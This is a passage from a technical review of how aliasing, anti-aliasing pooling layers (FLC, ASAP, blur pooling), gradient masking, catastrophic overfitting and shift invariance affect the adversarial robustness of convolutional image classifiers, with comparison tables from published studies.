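Grabinski and colleagues also trained several ResNet-18s themselves, and those results allow a comparison within the adversarially trained group. The aliasing figures are for the second layer, and the attack is PGD:

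| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| FGSM, full length | 90.9% | 7.1% | 9.3 |
| FGSM, stopped when PGD accuracy fell | 80.2% | 39.8% | 6.1 |
| FGSM, stopped when aliasing rose | 82.9% | 52.4% | 5.8 |
| "Free" adversarial training, a cheaper scheme | 83.9% | 48.1% | 5.6 |
| PGD | 85.1% | 56.4% | 6.3 |
| FGSM, a different recipe | 84.6% | 46.7% | 4.0 |

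Of the seven networks, the two least robust have the most aliasing. This pattern does not hold among the other five, where the most robust network has the most aliasing and the network with the least aliasing ranks fourth in robustness.

The timing during training is more suggestive. When FGSM training ran too long, accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped to zero, a collapse known as catastrophic overfitting, and aliasing jumped at the same point. The method in the fourth row of the table uses this jump as a warning signal and stops training when aliasing rises a third above its recent median. But aliasing may not cause the collapse, since a network that starts to rely on high frequencies during training would both alias more and become easier to attack with fine patterns.

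Adversarial training could reduce aliasing even if aliasing was not what made the network vulnerable. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), such training makes networks much more tolerant of high-frequency perturbations but more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. A network that has learned to ignore high frequencies will have less high-frequency content to alias.

To separate cause from side effect, an experiment has to change the aliasing directly. Grabinski and colleagues did a small test of this kind on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by changing only the downsampling layers of a small network:

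| Downsampling | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Aliasing | Robust accuracy, FGSM training | Aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | 0% | 7.2 | 83.3% | 5.2 |
| Max pooling | 0% | 27.1 | 37.7% | 12.1 |
| Average pooling | 0% | 7.9 | 78.5% | 4.4 |

The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ordinary training, a layer with a quarter of the aliasing made no difference at this strength. With FGSM training, max pooling did far worse than average pooling and strided convolution, which fits the idea that aliasing interferes with adversarial training. But these layers also differ in other ways, and average pooling was no more robust than strided convolution, despite having less aliasing.

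They also trained a fully connected network, which has no convolutions or strides, on the same digits. Its clean accuracy was 97.7% and its robust accuracy was zero. It did worse than the convolutional network against weaker attacks, those with limits below about 0.07. Grabinski and colleagues note that a fully connected network also compresses the image as it computes a label. It never drops every second pixel, though, so a network can be fragile without this kind of aliasing.

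### Anti-aliasing as a defence

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba made three changes to two standard networks, VGG11 and ResNet-50, to reduce aliasing at every layer that causes it.

They added a Kaiser filter, three to seven pixels wide, before every subsampling step. This filter closely approximates the ideal low-pass filter within a limited width. In each max-pooling layer, they added a second filter before the maximum is taken. Around each ReLU, they upsampled the feature map by two and blurred it. They chose how strongly to do this by approximating the ReLU with a fourth-degree polynomial, which has less than 1% mean squared error on normally distributed inputs.

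They found that blurring was not enough when an attacker had filled a feature map with high frequencies, because even a small leftover alias could then be large relative to the true signal. So they also changed the ReLU itself. Their quantile-adjusted ReLU looks at all the values Z in a channel, finds the value Z_q below which a fraction q of them lie, and computes

max(Z + max(−Z_q, 0), 0).

With q set to 0.4, the function checks whether more than 40% of the values in a channel are negative. If so, it adds the same amount to every value so that about 60% survive. For a channel containing −5, −4, −3, −1, 1 and 2, an ordinary ReLU gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, while the adjusted version first adds 3 and gives 0, 0, 0, 2, 4 and 5.

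The tests used CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (64×64-pixel images), with FGSM and 20-step PGD attacks under both L-infinity and L2 limits. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity PGD, with attack strengths presumably in units of 1/255.

| Network | Clean | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One blur on the input image | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
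| Anti-aliased | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |
| Adversarially trained, first two blocks anti-aliased | 83.0% | 74.2% | 62.6% | 39.5% |

The anti-aliased network, trained without perturbed images, kept most of its accuracy against the weakest attack. At strength 8, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell to almost zero, while adversarial training still gave 42.1% accuracy. Adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training slightly reduced robustness to these attacks.

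Under L2 limits, the combination did much better than adversarial training alone. These are the results for ResNet-50 under L2 PGD:

| Dataset and network | Clean | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 83.6% | 69.1% | 51.0% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10, both methods | 83.0% | 74.6% | 62.7% | 38.3% |
| TinyImageNet, adversarially trained | 55.6% | 48.1% | 40.4% | 26.3% |
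| TinyImageNet, both methods | 57.0% | 55.0% | 51.7% | 47.1% |

The adversarial training used only L-infinity attacks, so anti-aliasing seems to help it protect against L2 attacks as well. VGG11 also gained under L2, but by only 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 at strength 8, compared with 16 for ResNet-50.

The anti-aliased ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell sharply, by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 18.1 points on TinyImageNet, from 66.6% to 48.5%. The alias-free ConvNeXt lost about one point on ImageNet. The changes usually added 10% to 30% to the training time, while adversarial training typically added 200% to 300%.

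In a further experiment, anti-aliasing only the first two or three of a network's five blocks gave nearly all the benefit in most cases. Another experiment tested blurring without the adjusted ReLU, which did about as well as the full treatment in VGG11 but significantly worse in ResNet-50. The adjustment raises a channel until most of its values pass through the ReLU, which also makes the network more nearly linear. Some of ResNet-50's robustness may come from that rather than from reduced aliasing.

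On the project page for *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba describe aliasing as one weakness among others and write that anti-aliasing is "not the full picture".

### Gradient masking

Some changes to a network make harmful perturbations harder for FGSM and PGD to find but don't eliminate them. For example, if the loss becomes nearly flat or very jagged around each image, the gradient that these attacks follow no longer points reliably toward those perturbations. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a network look more robust than it is.

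In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, under the limits that the original papers had set.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that gradient masking is not a concern for their networks, because every operation is differentiable and works the same way in training and testing, and because the networks would not have trained properly if the gradients were useless. But training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, whereas an attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels. Athalye and colleagues also point out that differentiable operations can unintentionally cause masking, when following the gradient does not lead to the highest loss. For example, networks trained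 against one-step attacks are fully differentiable and train without difficulty, yet *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns that they can resist FGSM purely by masking their gradients.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than many-step ones.
- Attacks that cannot see inside the model do better than attacks that can.
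- Attacks with no limit on size still fail on some images.
- Random search finds perturbations that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the limit does not make attacks more successful.

The published results are enough to check the first and last signs. PGD beat FGSM in every comparison, which is reassuring. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that a large gap in PGD's favour is also suspicious, since a truly robust network should not lose much accuracy when the attack gets stronger. The anti-aliased ResNet-50 has such a gap on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy at attack strength 8 is 39.8% under FGSM and 5.7% under PGD. But the gap is almost as large for the untreated network (26.8% and 0%), so it is not evidence that anti-aliasing causes masking.

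The L2 results on TinyImageNet are harder to interpret. When the attack became four times stronger, the combined network's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 47.1% under PGD, and from 56.3% to 54.4% under FGSM. Attacks did become more successful, so the last sign of masking is not strictly present, but masking would produce curves this flat. The attack reduced the untreated network's accuracy to 0.4%, so a weak attack alone does not explain the result.

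The result may also have a benign explanation, because a bare stride-2 layer can halve the L2 size that an attacker needs, and two in a row can quarter it. Without that advantage, the combined network at strength 8 would be comparable to the adversarially trained one at strength 2, and their accuracies are close (47.1% and 48.1%). The comparison is rough, since convolutions mix neighbouring pixels before most subsampling steps, which reduces the attacker's advantage.

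A few more tests could settle the question. Carlini and colleagues recommend raising the attack strength until accuracy falls to random guessing, checking that doubling the number of steps does not reveal more perturbations, and trying gradient-free attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba stopped at strength 8 and used only gradient attacks. They also do not give the unit of their L2 strengths, so their figures are hard to compare with those for other defences.

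AutoAttack would cover much of this, since its four attacks include one that uses no gradients and two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, found that some of the four failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), nearly all networks without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, and two training methods that seemed to improve robustness under FGSM and PGD brought no improvement under AutoAttack (though the differences were not statistically significant). The 61.7% that anti-aliasing gave at strength 2 could therefore be considerably lower under AutoAttack.

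No independent group seems to have repeated the experiments with stronger attacks by late 2026, so the gain at low strength is promising but uncertain. The weakness at high strength is more certain, because a better attack could only lower the 5.7%. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) pursued the same goal, robustness without adversarial training, by changing the pooling.

### The frequencies that perturbations use

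A perturbation can exploit aliasing directly only if it contains frequencies above the Nyquist limit of some subsampling step. Researchers once widely assumed that adversarial perturbations were mostly high-frequency noise, which would fit this requirement, but later evidence is mixed.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that perturbations for an ordinary network contain more high frequencies than natural images do, but that removing high frequencies from the input did not make a network robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba got a similar result when they applied a single blur to the input. The blur helped ResNet-50 a little on CIFAR-10, but on TinyImageNet accuracy at strength 2 was 4.2% with the blur and 4.0% without it.

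*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) concluded that the frequencies in adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset and are not generally high or low. They differed greatly between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on images from ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that they also depend on which frequencies the network relies on. In its experiments, the high-frequency and low-frequency parts of a perturbation could each fool ordinary networks, though the high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10. Most of the experiments linking aliasing to robustness used CIFAR-10, so they may overstate the importance of aliasing for larger photographs.

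Adversarial training also changes which frequencies the perturbations occupy. Grabinski and colleagues found that AutoAttack's perturbations lay mostly at low frequencies for robust networks, but could lie anywhere in the spectrum for non-robust ones. After catastrophic overfitting, the perturbations moved to high frequencies.

When adversarial perturbations are high-frequency, aliasing is only one possible reason. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024) attributes the tendency toward high frequencies to convolution with small kernels that apply the same weights everywhere. That explanation would apply even to a network that never subsampled.

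Low-frequency perturbations can also alias, because each strided layer lowers the Nyquist limit. A ripple of 0.1 cycles per pixel passes through two stride-2 layers without aliasing, then aliases at the third. Activation functions can also turn a smooth perturbation into sharper patterns. But there is little evidence that aliasing this deep in the network matters much for robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba got most of their benefit from the first two or three blocks, and in the deepest downsampling layer that Grabinski and colleagues measured, robust networks aliased about as much as ordinary ones.

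## Pooling in the frequency domain and its effect on adversarial training

Blur pooling only weakens aliases, but a pooling layer that works in the frequency domain can remove them completely. One layer of this kind also kept a low-compute form of adversarial training from collapsing. This is some evidence that aliasing affects robustness, but not strong evidence, because other methods prevent the same collapse without changing the pooling layers.

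### From spectral pooling to FLC pooling

Rippel, Snoek and Adams (2015), in *Spectral Representations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced the idea as spectral pooling. The layer works in three steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of an M×N feature map, which gives M×N coefficients, and arrange them with frequency zero at the centre.
2. Keep the central H×W block and discard the rest.
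3. Transform the block back, which gives a feature map of H×W values.

To halve the height and width, the layer keeps the central quarter of the coefficients, those with horizontal and vertical frequencies below 0.25 cycles per pixel. The result is the same as applying an ideal low-pass filter and then subsampling by two, so nothing aliases. (Coefficients on the edge of the block need a small adjustment so that the output contains no imaginary numbers.)

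Rippel and colleagues wanted to preserve information rather than prevent aliasing. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so discarding the high ones changes the image little. Spectral pooling can also produce an output of any size, so a network can shrink its feature maps gradually, whereas max pooling with a stride of 2 discards three quarters of the values at once. Their best network had an error rate of 8.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best of the four earlier methods in their comparison had error rates of 9.8% and 34.6%. Rippel and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations.

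Wavelet pooling, a related method, uses a wavelet transform to split a feature map into a coarse band and three bands of detail, each half as high and half as wide as the original, and keeps only the coarse band. The filters that separate the bands are short, so some high frequencies leak into the coarse band and alias. With the Haar wavelet, the simplest one, the coarse band equals the output of 2×2 average pooling apart from a constant factor.

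In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) used the three steps of spectral pooling to remove aliasing. Their layer, FLC pooling, always halves the height and width and has no settings to tune. Despite its name, it keeps the low frequencies and cuts the high ones. They point out that a Gaussian blur cannot remove aliasing entirely, because its frequency response never reaches zero. An ordinary convolution would need a kernel as wide as the whole feature map to match FLC pooling.

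The guarantee covers only the subsampling step, so activation functions can still cause aliasing elsewhere in the network.

### Ringing and the Hamming window

A sudden cutoff in the spectrum causes ripples beside sharp edges in the feature map, an effect called ringing. For example, take a row of eight 0s followed by eight 1s and reduce it to eight values:

| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Plain subsampling | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
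| [1, 2, 1] blur, then subsampling | 0.25, 0, 0, 0, 0.75, 1, 1, 1 |
| FLC pooling | 0.25, −0.08, 0.06, −0.08, 0.75, 1.08, 0.94, 1.08 |
| ASAP pooling | 0.29, −0.05, 0.03, 0.00, 0.71, 1.05, 0.97, 1.00 |

FLC pooling overshoots by about 8% of the edge's height, and its ripples extend across the whole row. The blur causes no ripples because all its weights are positive.

The first value in the FLC row is 0.25, although the pixels around that position are all 0. This is because the Fourier transform treats the row as repeating endlessly, so the last pixel is next to the first, and the row jumps from 1 to 0 where its ends meet. (The blur in the table also wraps around, to make the comparison fair.) In a photograph whose left and right edges differ, the same kind of jump causes ringing along the border. Treating the input as repeating also means that a single FLC pooling layer handles circular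 shifts exactly, but not crop shifts.

ASAP pooling, from *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, reduces the ringing by multiplying the spectrum by a Hamming window before the cut. With the frequency f in cycles per pixel, the window is

H(f) = α + (1 − α)cos(2πf), where α = 25/46 ≈ 0.54.

The window equals 1 at frequency zero and falls to 0.54 at the cutoff of 0.25. The drop to zero at the cutoff is therefore about half as large as in FLC pooling, which makes the ripples smaller but doesn't remove them. Multiplying by this window has the same effect as blurring the feature map with weights of 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23, so ASAP pooling amounts to FLC pooling after a blur very close to Zhang's [1, 2, 1].

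In the paper's example pictures, ripples appear around a zebra's head after FLC pooling but not after ASAP pooling. The paper also compares the spectra of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images before and after downsampling. The average difference was 185 for ASAP, 240 for FLC and 174 for max pooling, but the standard deviations were more than a hundred times larger, so the comparison shows very little.

Repeated transforms also made images drift slightly to one side after several rounds of pooling. The paper attributes the drift to numerical errors from transforming one direction before the other, and corrects it by swapping rows and columns before every second transform.

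### Networks without adversarial training

Grabinski and colleagues first tested FLC pooling in a PreAct ResNet-18 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10:

| Test | Ordinary downsampling | FLC pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| FGSM, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 34.1% | 34.7% |
| PGD, L-infinity limit 1/255 | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| PGD, L2 limit 0.5 | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Corrupted images | 74.4% | 74.7% |

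They call the gain in robustness marginal and conclude that removing aliasing is not enough to make a network robust. The PGD attack still succeeded on about 90% of images, even though its limit of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual one. Accuracy rose more under the L2 attack than under the L-infinity ones, which fits the earlier argument that aliasing mainly helps attackers with an L2 limit.

FLC pooling had a larger effect on shift consistency, raising it from 86.5% with ordinary downsampling to 94.5%. The adaptive blur of Zou and colleagues reached 91.5%, while Zhang's blur pooling reached 86.2%, no better than ordinary downsampling. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that blur pooling suits larger images, but image size cannot be the whole explanation, since blur pooling worked well in Zhang's VGG on the small images of CIFAR-10. The architecture may matter, because the VGG downsampled with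 max pooling and a PreAct ResNet uses strided convolutions.

*Fix your downsampling ASAP!* tested four architectures on CIFAR-10, with five training runs for each. The table shows average accuracy under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

| Network | Ordinary | FLC pooling | ASAP pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.5% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 75.6% | 77.7% | 78.2% |
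| WideResNet-50-2 | 69.4% | 66.3% | 71.2% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 68.0% |

FLC pooling lowered robustness in two of the four networks, and ASAP pooling lowered it slightly in one. Under FGSM, the ordinary versions of WideResNet-50-2 and PreAct ResNet-18 did better than the versions with FLC or ASAP pooling. ASAP pooling still raised accuracy on corrupted images in all four networks, by 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points.

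These accuracies are far higher than the 7% to 10% that Grabinski and colleagues found under PGD at 1/255, so the attack or the training must have been very different. The networks were trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence and can make gradient attacks less effective.

On ImageNet, neither method gave useful protection. ResNet-50's accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, rose from 36.0% to 59.1% with FLC pooling and 57.7% with ASAP pooling, but no network exceeded 1.4% under APGD, a stronger attack, at 1/255. With ASAP pooling, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 50.8% on corrupted images and from 75.9% to 77.1% on clean ones, but MobileNet-v2 lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy. The ordinary networks used PyTorch's supplied weights, while the others were newly trained, so differences in training may explain part of these changes.

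### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for the sudden collapse of FGSM training. Accuracy under PGD often drops to zero within one epoch, while the network still appears robust to FGSM.

The cause is FGSM's linear approximation of the loss. If g is the gradient of the loss, a small perturbation δ raises the loss by about g·δ. FGSM takes the step that maximizes this product within the L-infinity limit. This single large step finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the allowed range, but it can miss the harmful perturbations if the gradient changes.

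In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a ResNet-18 through the collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the two gradients were almost unrelated. FGSM perturbations were now nearly harmless, and training on them no longer made the network more resistant to stronger attacks.

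In an experiment in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), FGSM perturbations led the collapsed network to correctly classify most of the images it had misclassified without them.

Small changes to training can prevent or delay the collapse. Wong and colleagues started each FGSM step from a random point within the limit instead of from the original image. In a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 44.0%, and increasing the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised it to 46.1%. With a step of 16/255, accuracy fell back to 0%. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start only delayed the collapse, from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

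### FGSM training with FLC pooling

Grabinski and colleagues trained networks with FGSM for 200 to 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, changing only the downsampling. They chose the settings for their early-stopping version by hand, ending training when accuracy under a multi-step attack fell. The table shows accuracy at 8/255:

| Version | PreAct ResNet-18, clean | PGD | AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
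|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 82.9% | 11.8% | 3.8% | 82.3% | 31.3% | 28.5% |
| Blur pooling | 86.2% | 1.3% | 0.06% | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive blur | 90.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.0% | 12.1% | 5.9% | 92.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FLC pooling | 84.8% | 38.4% | 36.7% | 84.9% | 39.5% | 38.4% |

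Only the networks with FLC pooling kept substantial robustness without early stopping. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was within two points of their accuracy under PGD, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain their robustness. The networks whose robustness collapsed mostly had higher clean accuracy, as expected from training on nearly harmless perturbations.

With early stopping, the smaller network reaches only 11.8% accuracy under PGD in the table, whereas Wong and colleagues got 38.9% by stopping early with the same architecture. The advantage of FLC pooling over early stopping may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

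On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, PGD accuracy was 1.3% with ordinary downsampling, 27.6% with early stopping and 36.3% with FLC pooling. FLC pooling scored higher under AutoAttack, at 49.6%, even though AutoAttack should be the stronger attack, so the AutoAttack figures for this dataset are hard to interpret. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack's settings do not suit CINIC-10.

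None of the networks collapsed on CIFAR-100, so the gains from FLC pooling there did not come from preventing a collapse. FLC pooling raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.1% to 15.4%, compared with 12.4% for blur pooling and 13.8% for wavelet pooling. It also raised clean accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, wavelet pooling did slightly better than FLC pooling (27.5% against 26.3%). Grabinski and colleagues attribute the absence of a collapse to the larger number of classes, but they also used a maximum learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.2, and slower learning may have delayed a collapse.

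For ImageNet, they compared a ResNet-50 with FLC pooling against published models at a limit of 4/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with FLC pooling | 63.5% | 27.3% |
| FGSM with a random start, Wong and colleagues | 55.6% | 26.2% |
| Multi-step training, Robustness library | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| Multi-step training, Salman and colleagues | 64.0% | 35.0% |

The gain over the earlier fast method is small and may have causes other than pooling. The network with FLC pooling was trained for 150 epochs, while Wong and colleagues trained theirs for 15. The attack used for the 27.3% figure is also unclear, because the original table has AutoAttack in its caption but PGD in its column heading. Wong and colleagues reported 30.2% under PGD for a model with almost the same clean accuracy, so the 26.2% is probably an AutoAttack figure. If the 27.3% comes from PGD,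 the network with FLC pooling may have been less robust than theirs.

ImageNet at 4/255 is also a poor test of whether a method prevents the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-50 with plain FGSM and ordinary downsampling at this limit, and it kept 30.6% accuracy under PGD. At 6/255, their plain FGSM network still did not collapse, but one with a random start did. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite at 6/255, which suggests the outcome can vary from run to run or with small training details.

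The clearest practical advantage of FLC pooling is its speed. On CIFAR-10, an epoch of the smaller network took 27.3 seconds with ordinary FGSM training, 34.5 with FLC pooling and 115.4 with PGD training. The PGD-trained network was only slightly more robust, with 40.4% accuracy against 38.4% for FLC pooling. The paper's table labels these accuracies as AutoAttack, but the FLC figure matches the PGD result elsewhere in the paper. Two other, more elaborate training methods reached 46.9% and 49.4%, taking 219 and 179 seconds per epoch respectively. On ImageNet, FLC pooling made no measurable difference to training time.

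### A repeat with different results

*Fix your downsampling ASAP!* repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10, with three runs for each network. These are the average accuracies under PGD at 8/255, with their standard deviations:

| Network | Ordinary | FLC pooling | ASAP pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.1 ± 14.9% | 32.2 ± 0.7% | 32.7 ± 0.6% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 23.4 ± 16.4% | 29.7 ± 11.8% | 37.6 ± 0.2% |
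| PreAct ResNet-18 | 32.5 ± 0.4% | 33.2 ± 0.2% | 33.2 ± 0.1% |

In this experiment, the ordinary PreAct ResNet-18 did not collapse in any run, but in the earlier paper the same architecture scored 0.2% with the same number of epochs, batch size, range of learning rates and FGSM limit. Without a collapse, FLC pooling improved robustness by only 0.7 points.

The large standard deviations suggest that some runs collapsed and others did not. For the ordinary ResNet-18, one run near 0% and two near 32% would give roughly the reported average and spread. For the WideResNet-50-2 with FLC pooling, two runs at about 38% and one at about 13% would fit the reported figures. FLC pooling therefore seems to make collapse less likely without always preventing it. ASAP pooling was stable in all three architectures, but three runs per architecture are too few to show that it always will be.

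### Whether aliasing causes the collapse

The aliasing measure from the previous section jumped when FGSM training collapsed, and FLC pooling, which removes that aliasing, often prevented the collapse. The second result is better evidence than the correlation alone, because the experiment changed the downsampling directly. But FLC pooling also removes high-frequency content from the input to later layers, and that alone could stabilise training.

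Andriushchenko and Flammarion's smallest experiment favours this second explanation. They trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four 3×3 filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, and it collapsed in the same way as the ResNet. One of its filters had become a Laplace filter, which detects fine detail and strongly amplifies high-frequency noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

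The network had no pooling layer, so the collapse does not depend on pooling. It may still have involved some aliasing, because the paper does not state the convolution's stride, and its mathematical analysis assumes non-overlapping patches. However, the amplification happens in the filter, before any values are discarded.

A test by Grabinski and colleagues is also evidence against aliasing as the main cause of the collapse. They downsampled each feature map twice, once with FLC pooling and once in the ordinary way, and added the results. This put the aliases back into the network, so the collapse should have returned if aliases caused it. But accuracy under PGD was 38.3%, almost the same as the 38.4% for FLC pooling alone. The network may have avoided the collapse because it still received a clean copy of the low frequencies and could learn to rely on it.

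The failure of blur pooling fits either explanation. A network can compensate for a weak blur by increasing its weights, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the weights of their Laplace filter grow after the collapse. Larger weights can restore a high-frequency pattern that a blur has reduced to a tenth of its strength, but not one that FLC pooling has removed completely. This would explain why reducing aliasing gave little protection while eliminating it often worked, but the same reasoning applies to high frequencies that never alias.

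Against networks with FLC pooling, AutoAttack altered the overall structure of the image instead of adding fine patterns. An attacker would have to do the same against any network that discards fine detail, whether or not that detail would have aliased.

Several methods prevent the collapse while keeping ordinary downsampling. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty to the training loss when gradient alignment falls. De Jorge and colleagues' Noise-FGSM adds strong random noise to each image before the FGSM step and does not clip the result to the attack limit. Noise-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness with a third of the computation, and also avoided the collapse in a WideResNet-28-10 and in longer training. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists newer remedies based on local linearity and on a different formulation of the training problem.

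Some of these methods also gave better results than FLC pooling. The table compares PreAct ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, with 50 steps and ten restarts in every case:

| Training | Downsampling | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FLC pooling | 84.8% | 38.4% |
| FGSM, random start and 10/255 step | Ordinary | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | Ordinary | 81.0% | 47.6% |
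| PGD, ten steps | Ordinary | 81.9% | 50.0% |

Under AutoAttack, the GradAlign network scored 44.5%, compared with 36.7% for FLC pooling. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the network with FLC pooling trained for 300 epochs and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's networks trained for 30. Long adversarial training tends to reduce robustness on test images even without a collapse. But GradAlign also prevented the collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs, with only a slight loss of robustness.

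High-frequency content therefore probably destabilises FGSM training partly through aliasing, but the collapse can be prevented without removing aliasing. A more direct test would apply the same sharp low-pass filter in a network that never subsamples, and so has no aliasing from subsampling. If the filter still prevented the collapse, its benefit would have to come from removing high frequencies in general.

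## Whether shift invariance itself lowers adversarial robustness

Most methods that reduce aliasing also make a network's predictions more stable under shifts. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this stability can itself make a network easier to attack. A classifier whose prediction must stay the same wherever an object appears cannot use the object's position, and in the simplest cases that leaves very little information for classifying the image.

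### Linear classifiers can use only the average

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and compares the score with a threshold. The image x has d pixels, and the weight vector w is scaled to length 1. The margin is the gap between the lowest score in the higher-scoring class and the highest score in the other. If the threshold is halfway between those two scores, an attacker needs an L2 change of half the margin to get the images closest to the threshold misclassified.

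Now require the classifier to give all circular shifts of an image the same label. Over the d possible shifts, every pixel value meets every weight exactly once, so the average score is

(1/d)(Σwᵢ)(Σxᵢ) = m(w)m(x), where m(v) = (1/√d)Σvᵢ.

The lowest score among the shifts of an image x is at most this average, and the highest score among the shifts of an image y from the other class is at least that image's average. The margin between them is therefore at most m(w)[m(x) − m(y)]. Because w has length 1, m(w) is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when all the weights are equal, so the best such classifier adds up the pixels. If the two classes overlap in average brightness, no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate them.

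Singla and colleagues illustrate this with two images on a grey background of value 0, one with a single white dot (+1) and the other with a single black dot (−1) in the same place. Without shift invariance, the classifier can put all its weight on the dot's pixel, which gives scores of 1 and −1 and a margin of 2. With shift invariance, the scores are 1/√d and −1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, so the margin is 2/√d. For a 32×32 image, d is 1,024 and the margin falls to 0.0625. An attacker can then bring the white-dot image to the threshold by darkening every pixel by 1/1,024, about an eighth of one step on the usual 0–255 scale.

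Trained networks behaved the same way. Singla and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a shift-invariant convolutional network on the two images, then searched for the smallest L2 change that flipped each network's prediction. Flipping the fully connected network's prediction took a change of about 1, which left a plain grey image. Flipping the convolutional network's took only about 1/√d, and the altered images looked the same as the originals.

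### The theorem on infinitely wide networks

The linear result assumes that the classifier is linear. A second theorem shows that, for a pair of images like the dots, certain networks become linear by themselves. It relies on earlier work showing that a very wide network trained by gradient descent behaves like kernel regression, which classifies an image z by its similarity to the training images. For a fully connected network with two layers and no offsets, the similarity is

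k(z, x) = (1/π)[2z·x(π − φ) + |z||x| sin φ],

where φ is the angle between z and x. If the training set consists of one image x and its negative −x, the classifier depends on the difference k(z, x) − k(z, −x). The sine terms cancel and leave 2z·x, which is linear in z. The corresponding convolutional network averages the similarity over all pairs of patches, and the same cancellation leaves a constant times (Σzᵢ)(Σxᵢ). Its decision depends only on the sum of the pixels, as in the linear case.

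The assumptions are narrow. The network has two layers, unlimited width, no bias terms, stride 1, wrap-around borders and global average pooling, and it trains on exactly two opposite images whose pixels do not sum to zero. The dot experiment suggests that unlimited width is not essential, but the other conditions matter more.

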